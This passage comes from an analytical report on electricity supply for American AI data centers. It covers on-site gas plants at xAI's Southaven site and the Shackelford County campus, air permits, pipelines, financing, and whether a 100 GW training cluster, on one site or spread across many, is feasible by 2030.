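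An island without engines or turbines may also produce too little current during a short circuit to trip ordinary breakers. Spinning generators deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault, but the electronics that connect batteries, solar panels and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. Synchronous condensers can supply the missing current, at extra cost. Fuel cells also need supercapacitors to follow a changing load. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a planned 2.45 GW fuel cell plant in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, and the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

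### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, showed how fast on-site power can be. It installed 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 in four months, using rented truck-mounted turbines of 16 MW each and 34 truck-mounted engine systems from the power supplier VoltaGrid. Shelby County, Tennessee, issued the air permits for the turbines.

For Colossus 2, the company split the project across a state border. The data center is in Memphis, a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi line. In July 2025, an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site on the other side, in Southaven, for the power plant. Mississippi's environmental regulator then told xAI that its turbines needed no air permit, because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, traced how the plant grew under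 that exemption:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI brings in 18 temporary turbines |
| March 2026 | Mississippi's Permit Board approves 41 permanent turbines with 1.2 GW |
| April 2026 | The civil rights group NAACP sues; it counts at least 27 temporary turbines with 495 MW |
| May 2026 | The site has 46 temporary turbines |
| July 2026 | The site has 69, and the state sets dates for removing them |
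| October 2026 | A federal judge twice refuses to dismiss the lawsuit |

If the 46 turbines in May had the same average size as the first 27, they would have produced about 840 MW, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of about 900 MW for the site. All 69 would have produced about 1.3 GW. xAI therefore assembled more than a gigawatt of generators in under a year, while new grid connections and large gas plants take several years.

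It did so without the usual pollution controls. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP, estimates that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of NOx a year, about seven times the level at which a plant normally needs the strictest federal review. That equals 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour if 495 MW runs nonstop. The permit for the permanent plant allows more than twice that generating capacity. xAI's application listed over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants of all kinds and more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

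The temporary turbines were supposed to be removed within 12 months, but supply problems delayed the permanent ones. In July, the state let 13 temporary units run past the deadline, three of them by up to five months. Most must be retired by April 2027 and the last by July 14, 2027. In early November, eight permitted turbines made from converted jet engines were in use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

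The lawsuit threatens the temporary units more directly. The Justice Department asked to join the case in support of xAI and to have it dismissed, calling the data center a matter of national security. Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case, Lin (2026) reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. On October 30, she ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that Mississippi's advice to xAI didn't bind the court, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

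The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the original 27 turbines counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, Colossus 2 costs its owner about $10.6 billion a year, so the company could afford the fines. An order to switch off the turbines would harm it much more. The NAACP has also appealed against the permit for the permanent plant, arguing that Mississippi should have required offsetting cuts in pollution because the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard.

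Even if xAI wins both cases, 1.2 GW won't be enough to run Colossus 2 at full load, which already takes an estimated 1.5 to 1.7 GW. Once the temporary turbines are gone, the site will need grid power or more permanent generators to run all its chips at once.

### The off-grid campus in Shackelford County

The campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI and Oracle in Shackelford County, Texas, is the largest test of permanent off-grid power. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered 2.3 GW of gas generation for it, which Pandey and colleagues called the largest order of its kind. VoltaGrid supplies the power as a service, much as a utility would. The plant consists of more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each, and about 541 would provide the full 2.3 GW.

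The plant's capacity is 64% larger than the data center's 1.4 GW of IT power, and most of the difference goes to cooling. On the hottest days, the site may need 1.4 to 1.5 times its IT power, or 2.0 to 2.1 GW. That leaves a spare margin of only 10–17%, well below the IEA's 30–70%, but it is workable because the plant has so many engines. If each engine runs 95% of the time, about 514 will be available on average, and there will hardly ever be fewer than the 494 needed for 2.1 GW. The margin is much wider in cooler weather.

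So many engines need constant maintenance. If each one needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the staff will do over 40 a week. Each engine also needs a major overhaul after 60,000 to 80,000 hours, or about every 7.5 to 10 years, so the plant will eventually need 54 to 72 overhauls a year. VoltaGrid usually pairs its engines with synchronous condensers to handle load swings.

Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the campus was about to start operating, less than a year after the order. That is faster than the normal wait for engines, so VoltaGrid probably already had some in production. But Epoch AI doesn't expect the whole campus to be complete until the end of 2028.

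### Orders and operating plants

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generators to power AI, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American IT capacity by the end of the year. A site needs more generating capacity than IT power, and at Shackelford's ratio, 3 GW of IT power takes about 5 GW of generators, or 7% of the orders.

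Using satellite images, the IEA found in April 2026 that developers had begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the on-site gas projects planned for American data centers. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the full report, gives 5.6 GW under construction out of 70 GW proposed, or 8%. The difference is probably due in part to the IEA's share including sites where land is being cleared. That share may also be based on the number of projects rather than gigawatts, which would make it higher because small projects tend to start sooner.

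| Measure | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Firm generator orders, September 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 75 |
| On-site capacity proposed at data centers (IEA) | 70 |
| On-site capacity under construction (IEA) | 5.6 |
| American IT capacity on on-site power, end of 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | About 3 |
| Data center load on on-site gas by 2030 (IEA) | 15–27 |

Forecasts for later years differ widely. SemiAnalysis expects several straight years of triple-digit growth, meaning capacity at least doubles each year. Doubling from 3 GW gives 24 GW of IT power at the end of 2029 and 48 GW at the end of 2030. Supplying 48 GW would take about 79 GW of generators, more than all of today's orders. The IEA's range is much lower, and it doubts that on-site gas is a faster route at scale while turbines are scarce. However, it published that forecast before most of the second-quarter orders. SemiAnalysis has better data on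 orders, but it acknowledges that some buyers have paid deposits without having a site, so an order doesn't show that a plant will run by a particular date.

### Finance

Connecting a site to the grid used to cost a developer a few million dollars up front. An off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and much of that is due early as equipment deposits. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer before they lend. The customer wants a believable opening date before signing, and the developer can't give one until it has paid the deposits.

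Companies have financed on-site power in three ways. xAI built its own plant, probably with shareholders' money. Some data center developers include the power plant in the rent. Others bring in a separate power company, which signs its own contract with the customer. This arrangement splits the cost, but if either the plant or the data center is late, the customer may have to pay for the finished one while it sits idle. Suppliers such as VoltaGrid make the arrangement easier by selling electricity under long contracts instead of selling generators.

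Sites with a strong customer can afford their own power plant. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt serving AI users can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to cover the plant's cost in about 20 days. That estimate depends on today's prices and full use of the chips, and it doesn't apply to a developer who hasn't yet found a customer.

### Air permits

American air permits depend mainly on a plant's potential to emit: the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full power all year. For NOx:

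tons a year = megawatts × 8,760 × grams per kilowatt-hour ÷ 907

Above 250 tons a year, an engine or simple-cycle turbine plant needs a full federal review. The developer must model the plant's effect on air quality, install the best available pollution controls and usually supply a year of monitoring data. The limit for combined-cycle plants is 100 tons. It is lower still in places with bad smog, where the developer must also pay other polluters in the area to cut their emissions. Holbrook and colleagues use 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour for a plant with good controls. At that rate, the largest plant that avoids the review is small:

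| Location and plant | Limit for NOx | Largest plant under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-air area, engines or simple-cycle turbines | 250 tons | 259 MW |
| Clean-air area, combined cycle | 100 tons | 104 MW |
| Northern Virginia or Phoenix | 100 tons | 104 MW |
| Chicago, Salt Lake City or Las Vegas | 50 tons | 52 MW |
| Dallas or Houston | 25 tons | 26 MW |

Any plant that emits 100 tons or more also needs a federal operating permit, but the developer can apply for it up to a year after opening. The law gives regulators a year to decide on a full review once the application is complete, and preparing the application can take months more. Portable engines that stay for less than 12 months are exempt. Under the federal rule behind the Southaven dispute, the exemption doesn't cover turbines that burn 10 million Btu of fuel an hour or more, which a turbine of about 1 MW would do.

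Developers can also promise to limit a large plant's running hours to keep its permitted emissions below 250 tons. Oracle's Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus for OpenAI, tried this with two separate plants. One could emit 521 tons, and the developer requested a cap of 248.9. The state found limits so close to 250 tons unenforceable, so the developer lowered both caps to 245. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons in total.

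Despite the switch, the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceedings in August and refused on September 1 to let them resume. Fuel cells have been easier to permit elsewhere. Texas approved a 560 MW fuel cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee, though the permit showed only that the design met a standard set of limits, not that the project had a customer, financing or gas.

### Gas pipelines

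A pipeline near the site is of little use unless the developer has a firm contract for enough gas. The Nexus campus in Hubbard, Texas, has contracted 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. Its permit application covers 5,230 MW, about seven times as much. The same rate of gas use, about 200 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt, can be used to check other engine plants.

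Building the gas pipeline can take longer than installing the generators. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline to the power plants for Meta's Hyperion campus will take 19 months from federal filing to first gas delivery. The process is easier in Texas, where a pipeline that stays within the state needs approval only from the Texas Railroad Commission, plus federal permits for any water crossings. Developers there increasingly build their own pipelines, but developers of private lines can't force landowners to sell, so one refusal means a new route.

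Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026, but that month passed without an approved route. Its builder now promises February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas to arrive in April or May and the full 2.45 GW to be available in mid-2028. They found 33 comparable pipeline projects, and federal regulators approved none of them as fast as the February date would require.

### Labor

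A large gas plant needs about one construction worker for every two megawatts at the peak of construction, which is up to a quarter of the workforce on a gigawatt campus. The harder problem is finding workers in the right trades. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200 of them. Engine plants don't need boilermakers, but they compete with the data center for electricians. SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of 288,000 workers across data center construction in 2027. Factory-built sections can cut the work on site by more than half. Fuel cells don't need the scarce trades, but nobody has installed them at gigawatt scale.

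### Turning an announcement into gigawatts

An auditor can reduce an announced on-site plant to a usable estimate in seven steps:

1. Start from the generators on order. A press release or a permit application often covers several times as much.
2. Cap that number by the gas under firm contract, at about 200 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt of engines.
3. Check the air permit. Treat a permit under appeal as unsettled, and count temporary generators only until the date when they must leave.
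4. Allow for spares. Divide by 1.3 to 1.7, or by about 1.15 for a plant with hundreds of small engines.
5. Find the date when the last requirement will be met, whether that is the generators, transformers, pipeline or permit.
6. Discount for the stage the project has reached, using the table below.
7. Remove double counting. A site with a full-sized grid connection still uses grid headroom, and an existing plant or a resold turbine is not new supply.

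| Stage | Share to count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 100% | – |
| Under construction, due within a year | 60% | Goldman Sachs' discount for data centers |
| Under construction, due within two years | 50% | The same |
| Not yet under construction, by 2030 | 15–33% | IEA's forecast for 2030, less what is already under construction |
| No customer and no construction | 0% | – |

These are averages, so they work better for a list of projects than for one site. The table applies them to five announced projects for the end of 2028. The shares for projects not yet under construction are for 2030, so they are upper limits for 2028:

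| Project | Announced | Ordered or contracted | Load it could carry | Counted for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW | 2.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Project Jupiter | 2.45 GW | 2.45 GW | 1.9 GW | 0.6 GW at most |
| Nexus, Hubbard | 5.2 GW | 0.75 GW | 0.6 GW | 0.2 GW at most |
| SB Energy and SoftBank, Ohio | 9.2 GW | 9.2 GW, if the turbines are under contract | 5.4–7.1 GW | 2.3 GW at most |
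| Fermi America, Amarillo | 17 GW | – | – | 0 |

Project Jupiter's campus is under construction, but its power plant has neither a final permit nor a pipeline, so it gets the lower discount. Fermi's site had no tenant and no buildings in April 2026, according to Energy Central. The five projects add up to 36 GW announced and about 4 GW counted. The Ohio plant couldn't reliably supply the 10 GW campus alone, so the campus would need several gigawatts from the grid.

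A national total is safer to estimate from capacity that is running. If the 3 GW of IT power expected at the end of 2026 doubles or triples in 2027, on-site plants will supply 6 to 9 GW of IT power, or about 8 to 12 GW with cooling. On-site power could cover at most 12 GW of the 28 to 39 GW that American AI would have to add in 2026 and 2027 to reach Dean's forecast. The grid would have to supply the other 16 to 31 GW, which is at least half of the firm capacity that the country is adding in those years.

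## Could one 100-gigawatt training cluster exist by about 2030?

The largest power figure in either scenario is Aschenbrenner's 100 GW training cluster for 2030. People who argue about it often have different claims in mind, and the answer depends on which one they mean:

| Claim | What it would take | Verdict for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| One campus draws 100 GW | More power than most of Texas uses at its peak, delivered to one place | Practically impossible |
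| One training run draws 100 GW across many campuses | About 380 GW of AI nationwide, if one run uses a quarter of it | Very unlikely |
| All AI in the United States draws 100 GW | About 68 GW more than in late 2026 | Plausible, though it could come a year or two late |

Aschenbrenner's table describes one cluster, so it can be right only if the first or second claim is true. Most forecasts that mention 100 GW support only the third.

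### Extending the trend in site size

The largest AI site had 946 MW of IT power in June 2026, and the record was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the largest site would reach about 41 GW at the end of 2030 and 100 GW in January 2032. If the 100 GW includes cooling, the date moves up to the second half of 2031.

Small changes in the growth rate move these dates by years. The table uses the 8 to 13 months that Epoch AI's data allow for the doubling time, then two cases that start from the 2,263 MW site planned for May 2028:

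| Assumption | Largest site, end of 2030 (IT power) | Reaches 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 8 months | 106 GW | December 2030 |
| Doubles every 10 months | 41 GW | January 2032 |
| Doubles every 13 months | 17 GW | September 2033 |
| Known plans to May 2028, then doubles every 10 months | 20 GW | December 2032 |
| Known plans to May 2028, then the same pace | 7.5 GW | 2036 |

If the trend in the first row continued, Aschenbrenner would be right, but that trend is a weak basis for a forecast. It comes from six records over 22 months, during which the largest site grew fourfold, and reaching 100 GW would take another hundredfold increase. Known plans for 2028 reach only half the power that the trend projects for that year.

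Developers are still announcing new sites, so the last row is probably too low. On November 27, 2026, Elon Musk named a campus of up to 6 GW that SpaceX wants to build in Cochise County, Arizona, Colossus 3, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). To keep the record on trend, the whole campus would have to be running by about the middle of 2028, and OpenAI's planned 10 GW campus would have to open in full around the end of that year. The county hasn't yet voted on Colossus 3, and SpaceX estimates that the grid upgrades would cost $3.6 billion.

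Even together, these two campuses would have less than a sixth of the power of Aschenbrenner's cluster. Morales (2026) reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the world's 93 large "AI factories" in a recent IEA count have a combined projected capacity of about 50 GW, about half of what one 100 GW site would need.

### What a 100 GW site would need

A trend in site size doesn't show where the electricity would come from. If the site generated its own, it could use any of the machines already on order for smaller campuses, in these numbers:

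| Equipment | Size of one unit | Units for 100 GW | With spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines like the permanent ones at Southaven | 29 MW | 3,400 | 4,600 |
| Engines like those in Shackelford County | 4.25 MW | 23,500 | 27,000 |
| Large power-station turbines | 400 MW | 250 | 320 |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | 333,000 | – |

The turbines would fill 83 plants the size of the permanent one at Southaven. The engine order would be about 43 times the size of the Shackelford County order, and the engines would need nearly 2,000 minor services a week. The 320 large turbines would about equal the number of its biggest model that GE Vernova has commissioned or has under contract. Bloom Energy would need 50 years to make the fuel cells at its planned rate of 2 GW a year.

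The country probably has enough gas for a 100-gigawatt site, but pipelines would have to carry about 20 billion cubic feet a day to one place. The Nexus campus in Texas has a firm contract for less than 1% of that amount.

Bringing the power in over the grid would be no easier. A 100 GW site would need the output of about 15 plants the size of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest in the United States at 6.8 GW. The highest-capacity American transmission corridors, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, can each carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. The site would need 14 to 17 of these corridors, and new transmission lines typically take about ten years to build.

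Solar power would avoid both the turbine queue and the pipelines. At the ratios of Crusoe's small solar site in Nevada, a 100 GW cluster would need about 450 GW of panels and 2,400 GWh of batteries. That is three times the panel capacity of all large American solar plants at the end of 2025. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by Patel and Dean, estimates that panels for a 1 GW site cover about 20,000 acres and take 30,000 workers to install. For 100 GW, that would be 2 million acres, an area larger than Delaware, and 3 million workers to install all the panels at once. Panels in fixed rows would need less than a third of the land and far fewer workers, but the batteries would still be a problem.

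A developer could combine all of these, and none is physically impossible. But each would take a large share of a national or world supply, and all would have to reach the same site within four years. Most of the deadlines for ordering the turbines have passed, and nobody has announced a site of this size. The single-site claim therefore fails regardless of chip supply or funding.

### How a training run can span many sites

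The second claim avoids most of these problems, because a hundred 1 GW sites could each use the power available nearby. Whether they can train one model together depends on how much data they have to exchange and how fast.

In training, the chips process a large batch of data and compute the gradient, the set of adjustments to make to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior). The simplest way to divide this work among sites is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients, update their copies identically and start the next batch. They need to communicate only once per batch, so the links between them can be much slower than those inside a data center.

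Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run near 23 gas plants shows what this takes. The plants have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, and a ring of fiber 4,800 km long connects the sites. The arithmetic goes like this:

1. The cluster has about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of peak speed. That is enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up its text.
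2. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve the adjustments. Epoch AI extrapolates that limit to 1.1 billion tokens. The run therefore takes 1.8 million batches, each lasting about 4.8 seconds.
3. The exchange may take up to 5% of that time, or about 250 milliseconds. In the worst case, this adds five days to the run.
4. Light in fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a trip around the ring takes 24 milliseconds. The switches along the way add almost nothing.
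5. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link of 6 petabits per second sends it in about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange takes about 215 milliseconds in total, so it fits within the time available. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost little compared with the buildings and servers. Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, while the buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion.

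The same method can be extended to 100 GW. With the same chips and run length, the training run would be ten times as large. Epoch AI's assumptions then imply a bigger model, a bigger batch and less time for each one:

| | 10 GW, Epoch AI's design | 100 GW, same assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 5 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Model size | 72 trillion parameters | 230 trillion parameters |
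| Time per batch | 4.8 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Time allowed for the exchange | 250 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds |
| Capacity of each link | 6 petabits per second | 34 petabits per second |
| Cost of the network | $0.4 billion | About $3 billion, for 100 sites |

A longer ring of 11,000 km, enough to link major data centers across the country, would need 47 petabits per second and cost around $5 billion. Either ring would cost a tiny fraction of the $3 to $5 trillion needed for a 100 GW cluster. The extrapolated batch size is the weakest assumption, because nobody has trained a model near this scale. If the useful batch were ten times smaller, the sites would have to exchange gradients ten times as often, and each exchange would have to finish in less than the 24 milliseconds light takes to go around the shorter ring. Developers would then have to accept a slower run or use methods that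 exchange less data.

Epoch AI deliberately chose the hardest case to divide, in which all the computing goes into one pass over a huge body of text. Much of the work in modern training, such as generating synthetic data and letting a model practice tasks, is easier to divide because it needs little communication between sites.

### What companies have done so far

Companies have trained across sites at shorter distances or smaller scale. Besides Google's Gemini runs, Nvidia tested data parallelism in May 2025 on a model with 340 billion parameters, between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network to connect large AI sites in different regions for training. TBPN Digest (2026), the most recent report, is a secondhand summary of an interview with SemiAnalysis. It describes Google running jobs over several sites up to 100 miles apart, a distance at which the one-way delay in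 the fiber is under a millisecond.

Spreading a run across sites also creates practical problems. Links between sites can fail, the software is more complicated, and the developer needs several sets of permits. A spread-out cluster would also perform poorly if a new training method needed much more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to combine sites mainly for runs above about 10 GW.

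Finding the power for 100 GW is harder than linking the sites. The 23 plants that Epoch AI examined have about 10 GW of spare capacity in total, and Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular plants probably couldn't supply that much. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of its maximum annual output because it runs at peak hours. A data center using it all year would have to slow down during those hours, or the grid would lose a plant it relies on. A 100 GW run would also use all 98 GW that the Duke study found for customers who give up 0.5% of their energy, leaving nothing for other companies' data centers.

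### How the estimated limits have moved

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much power one training run could get by 2030. For a single campus it gave 1 to 5 GW. It based this on companies' plans, on Northern Virginia's expected growth from 5 to 10 GW of data centers, and on a remark by the chief executive of NextEra, a large utility, that a 5 GW site would be hard to find but 1 GW sites existed. For a run spread over many sites it gave 2 to 45 GW, with a central estimate of 8 GW:

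1. American data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity. Growing 15% a year, they would reach 90 GW by 2030.
2. Other computing would need 60 GW of that, which left 30 GW for AI.
3. Epoch AI's guess that one run might use 26% of the country's AI capacity then gives 8 GW.

Others reached similar conclusions about single sites. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, expected in 2024 that staying at the frontier would take 5 GW clusters within five years, probably spread over several campuses. In *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* (early 2025), Bye thought that the country might have one 5 GW site by 2030 and that it was very unlikely to have more than three.

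These estimates are now largely outdated. In late 2026, the United States probably reached the 30 GW of AI capacity that Epoch AI had projected for 2030. The single-site range has held up better, since the largest site now draws 1.5 to 1.7 GW, but companies have announced campuses that would exceed the range.

The last step of Epoch AI's method is still useful for estimating the largest run's power from the national total. If American AI draws 100 GW in 2030, one run could use about 26 GW. At the same share, American AI would have to draw about 380 GW for one run to use 100 GW. That is three quarters of the country's average electricity output in 2025. Even RAND's forecast, which extrapolates chip production, gives the United States only about 235 GW of AI demand in 2030. The leading company could instead take a much larger share of the chips than Epoch AI assumed, but it would have to outbid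 every rival.

Aschenbrenner's compute figure is much closer to feasible than his power figure. His 100 million H100e would need about 33 GW with late-2030 chips, and a 26 GW run would use nearly 80 million. A spread-out 26 GW run would be an extreme result, but it requires only that the national total reach 100 GW and that one company concentrate its chips on that run.

### 100 GW across the country

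The third claim has serious forecasts behind it. Ostrovsky finds that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the recent trend continues, compared with an average of 120 GW for the whole of American industry in 2025. Other forecasts fall on both sides:

| Source | Conversion | US AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | None | Over 50 GW |
| IEA | 99–114 GW worldwide × 72% | 71–82 GW |
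| Ostrovsky | Trend continues | 100 GW |
| RAND | 327 GW worldwide × 72% | 235 GW |

McKinsey's *Powering AI* includes a scenario in which data centers of all kinds add about 84 GW of IT load by 2030, or about 120 GW of total power demand. It also finds that developers' requests for connections total nine times the amount in that scenario, so the requests are a poor guide to how much will be built.

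Getting from about 32 GW in late 2026 to 100 GW means adding 68 GW in four years. If firm capacity grows by 15 GW a year at first and 20 GW a year by the end of the decade, as SemiAnalysis expects, the grid will gain about 70 GW. If other customers take a third of that, 47 GW is left. On-site gas would add 11 to 23 GW beyond what is already running, based on the IEA's range. The total is 58 to 70 GW, which would be just about enough if every estimate held and no project was delayed. Flexible connections could cover a shortfall of 10 GW, but few customers can buy them so far.

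Two estimates by financial analysts suggest that the margin is thin. Moody's expects data centers to need 45 GW of new generation through 2030, including more than 30 GW of gas, at a cost of $110 billion, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). That would be enough for roughly 77 GW of AI if all of it went to AI and existing plants supplied nothing extra. At S&P Global, Levitt and Giuffre compared about 70 GW of spare capacity in the hours when supply is tightest with 85 GW of data center requests, which would need about 100 GW of generating capacity. They expect buyers to pay a premium for supply that helps in those hours, but don't conclude that the demand will go unmet.

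### Is power the binding constraint?

People disagree partly because they are discussing different claims. In 2024, Epoch AI named power as the constraint most likely to stop training runs from growing, ahead of chips. By December 2025, four of its researchers were arguing in the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Neither that argument nor Ostrovsky's later version depends on a 100 GW campus. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant has a capacity of only about 7 GW, and he expects companies to link several sites if they need more.

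Ostrovsky thinks American electricity supply will probably keep up. American generation has barely grown for decades, but Ostrovsky attributes this to flat demand, because the inflation-adjusted price of electricity has stayed about the same. If the country had been unable to build, prices should have risen. Power also costs little compared with chips, so companies will pay for it, and xAI's quick start at Colossus 1 shows how fast a determined company can get power.

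The United States has also built quickly before, adding 250 GW of gas capacity, net of closures, between 2000 and 2010. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, considers 75 to 100 GW of new generation by 2030 technically possible and attributes most of the difficulty to institutions and regulation.

Large technology companies have begun to secure on-site generation. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in the first eight or nine months of 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google, previously the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas plants and another 200 GW of fossil plants on the grid, driven partly by AI demand. The research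 firm Cleanview found 97 GW of on-site generation planned at about 60 data centers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*. The 80 GW gap between the two counts shows how loosely "planned" is applied to projects at different stages.

Optimists can also point to help from the federal government. Brookfield, an investment company, and NextEra plan a $100 billion campus with 4.6 GW of its own generation on federal land at the Energy Department's site in Paducah, Kentucky (Patel, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*, Power Magazine). In July 2025, Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It proposed that the government lease federal land to avoid state and local zoning, cover many data centers with one environmental review, and use the Energy Department's authority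 to avoid state reviews of transmission lines.

In an emergency, the US government could go further and give one cluster priority over all other turbine buyers. But GE Vernova, the sole American company among the three big makers, plans to make enough heavy-duty turbines by mid-2029 for only about 45 GW of firm power. Even if the cluster got all of them, it would have less than half of the 100 GW it needs.

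Doubts about a cluster this large start with the time it takes to deliver electricity. CSIS assumes that power supply is the tightest limit on American computing, but its paper doesn't test that assumption against limits on chips or money. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that debates over gas, nuclear and solar are a distraction, because the harder problem is getting power to where customers need it. On-site plants avoid that problem, but Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem* reports on a study that found they probably won't prevent a large shortfall.

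Individual projects also run into small problems that forecasts leave out. The Information has reported on a Chinese transformer that had to be rebuilt, a gas pipeline with no capacity left and fiber work that flooded an aquifer. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

Local opposition adds delays that money can't always remove. Voltgrid News reports that Arizona's attorney general has asked Cochise County to postpone its December 9 vote on Colossus 3. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on very large data centers in July 2026, and the state hasn't decided whether the order covers a 500 MW project next to Tonawanda Seneca land. The tribe and the Sierra Club are suing over that project, according to a Guardian story summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. A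 100 GW run spread over a hundred sites would need approval from dozens of places, while a single site would face one very large dispute.

The two sides disagree mostly about a few facts that can be checked over the next two years. One is how many of the on-site power plants on order will end up running, since few have so far. If running capacity doubles every year, as SemiAnalysis expects, the optimists will be right about the national total. Another is whether large customers accept power cuts on the hottest days, which would make room for tens of gigawatts without new plants.

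The third is whether chips are waiting for electricity. If power were already the main limit, uninstalled chips would pile up. That doesn't seem to have happened in 2025, since CoreWeave was installing its chips faster by the end of the year. But one company's record isn't conclusive, and spare grid capacity has shrunk since then. The IEA also expects a memory shortage, and power may become the main limit only after that ends.

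None of these facts would make a single 100 GW site feasible. The optimists have a good case for the national total, which is compatible with the doubters' good case that any one project will be late.

### Could another country build it?

China could supply the power. It added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. At 15–20% of their rated output, the Chinese plants would produce 65 to 87 GW on average, so about a year and a half of construction at that rate would generate enough energy for a 100 GW cluster. Running the cluster at night would also require storage or other plants. David Fishman, who studies China's power sector, told Fortune (2025) that the country's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's annual consumption.

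China is also the largest manufacturer of almost everything such a site needs except the chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that China makes about 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, against 20 GW in the United States, and leads in transformers and switchgear. The Chinese state could direct its grid company to build where a cluster needed power, whereas American companies compete for existing capacity.

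Chips are the obstacle to a 100 GW cluster in China. AI Futures Project puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 15%. That share of RAND's 327 GW for 2030 would be 49 GW for the whole country, spread among many companies. Less efficient Chinese chips would draw more power for the same computing, but that wouldn't give China more chips. The largest Chinese sites are also small. Epoch AI puts Alibaba's site in Zhangbei at 169 MW in January 2026, somewhat below ByteDance's in Ulanqab. To reach 100 GW, a Chinese cluster would have to grow faster than the size of the largest American cluster has, with a smaller supply of chips. This could change in the 2030s if Chinese chip factories catch up.

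The Gulf states can buy American chips when Washington allows it, but they would have to import most of the power equipment. IFP noted in 2024 that power shortages in the United States were already leading American firms abroad. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and the data center company Scala had proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil, a twentieth the size of Aschenbrenner's cluster. Saudi Arabia and Qatar buy turbines from the same three makers as everyone else, so a 100 GW cluster there would take the same 78% of those makers' output as one in Texas.

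War has also made the Gulf a less certain place to build. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Could AI speed up the construction?

AI would have little time to shorten today's lead times before the end of 2030, even if it speeds up research and then industry as both scenarios expect. Kokotajlo's latest median for a milestone close to a superhuman coder is mid-2028. That would leave two and a half years, and software skills would first have to lead to faster factories and construction.

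AI could shorten the analysis and paperwork soonest. These make up much of the work in grid studies, permit applications, engineering drawings and construction schedules, which together take years. Patel and Dean also suggest that developers could ship finished modules from factories instead of building each data center by hand, and better design tools might help with this.

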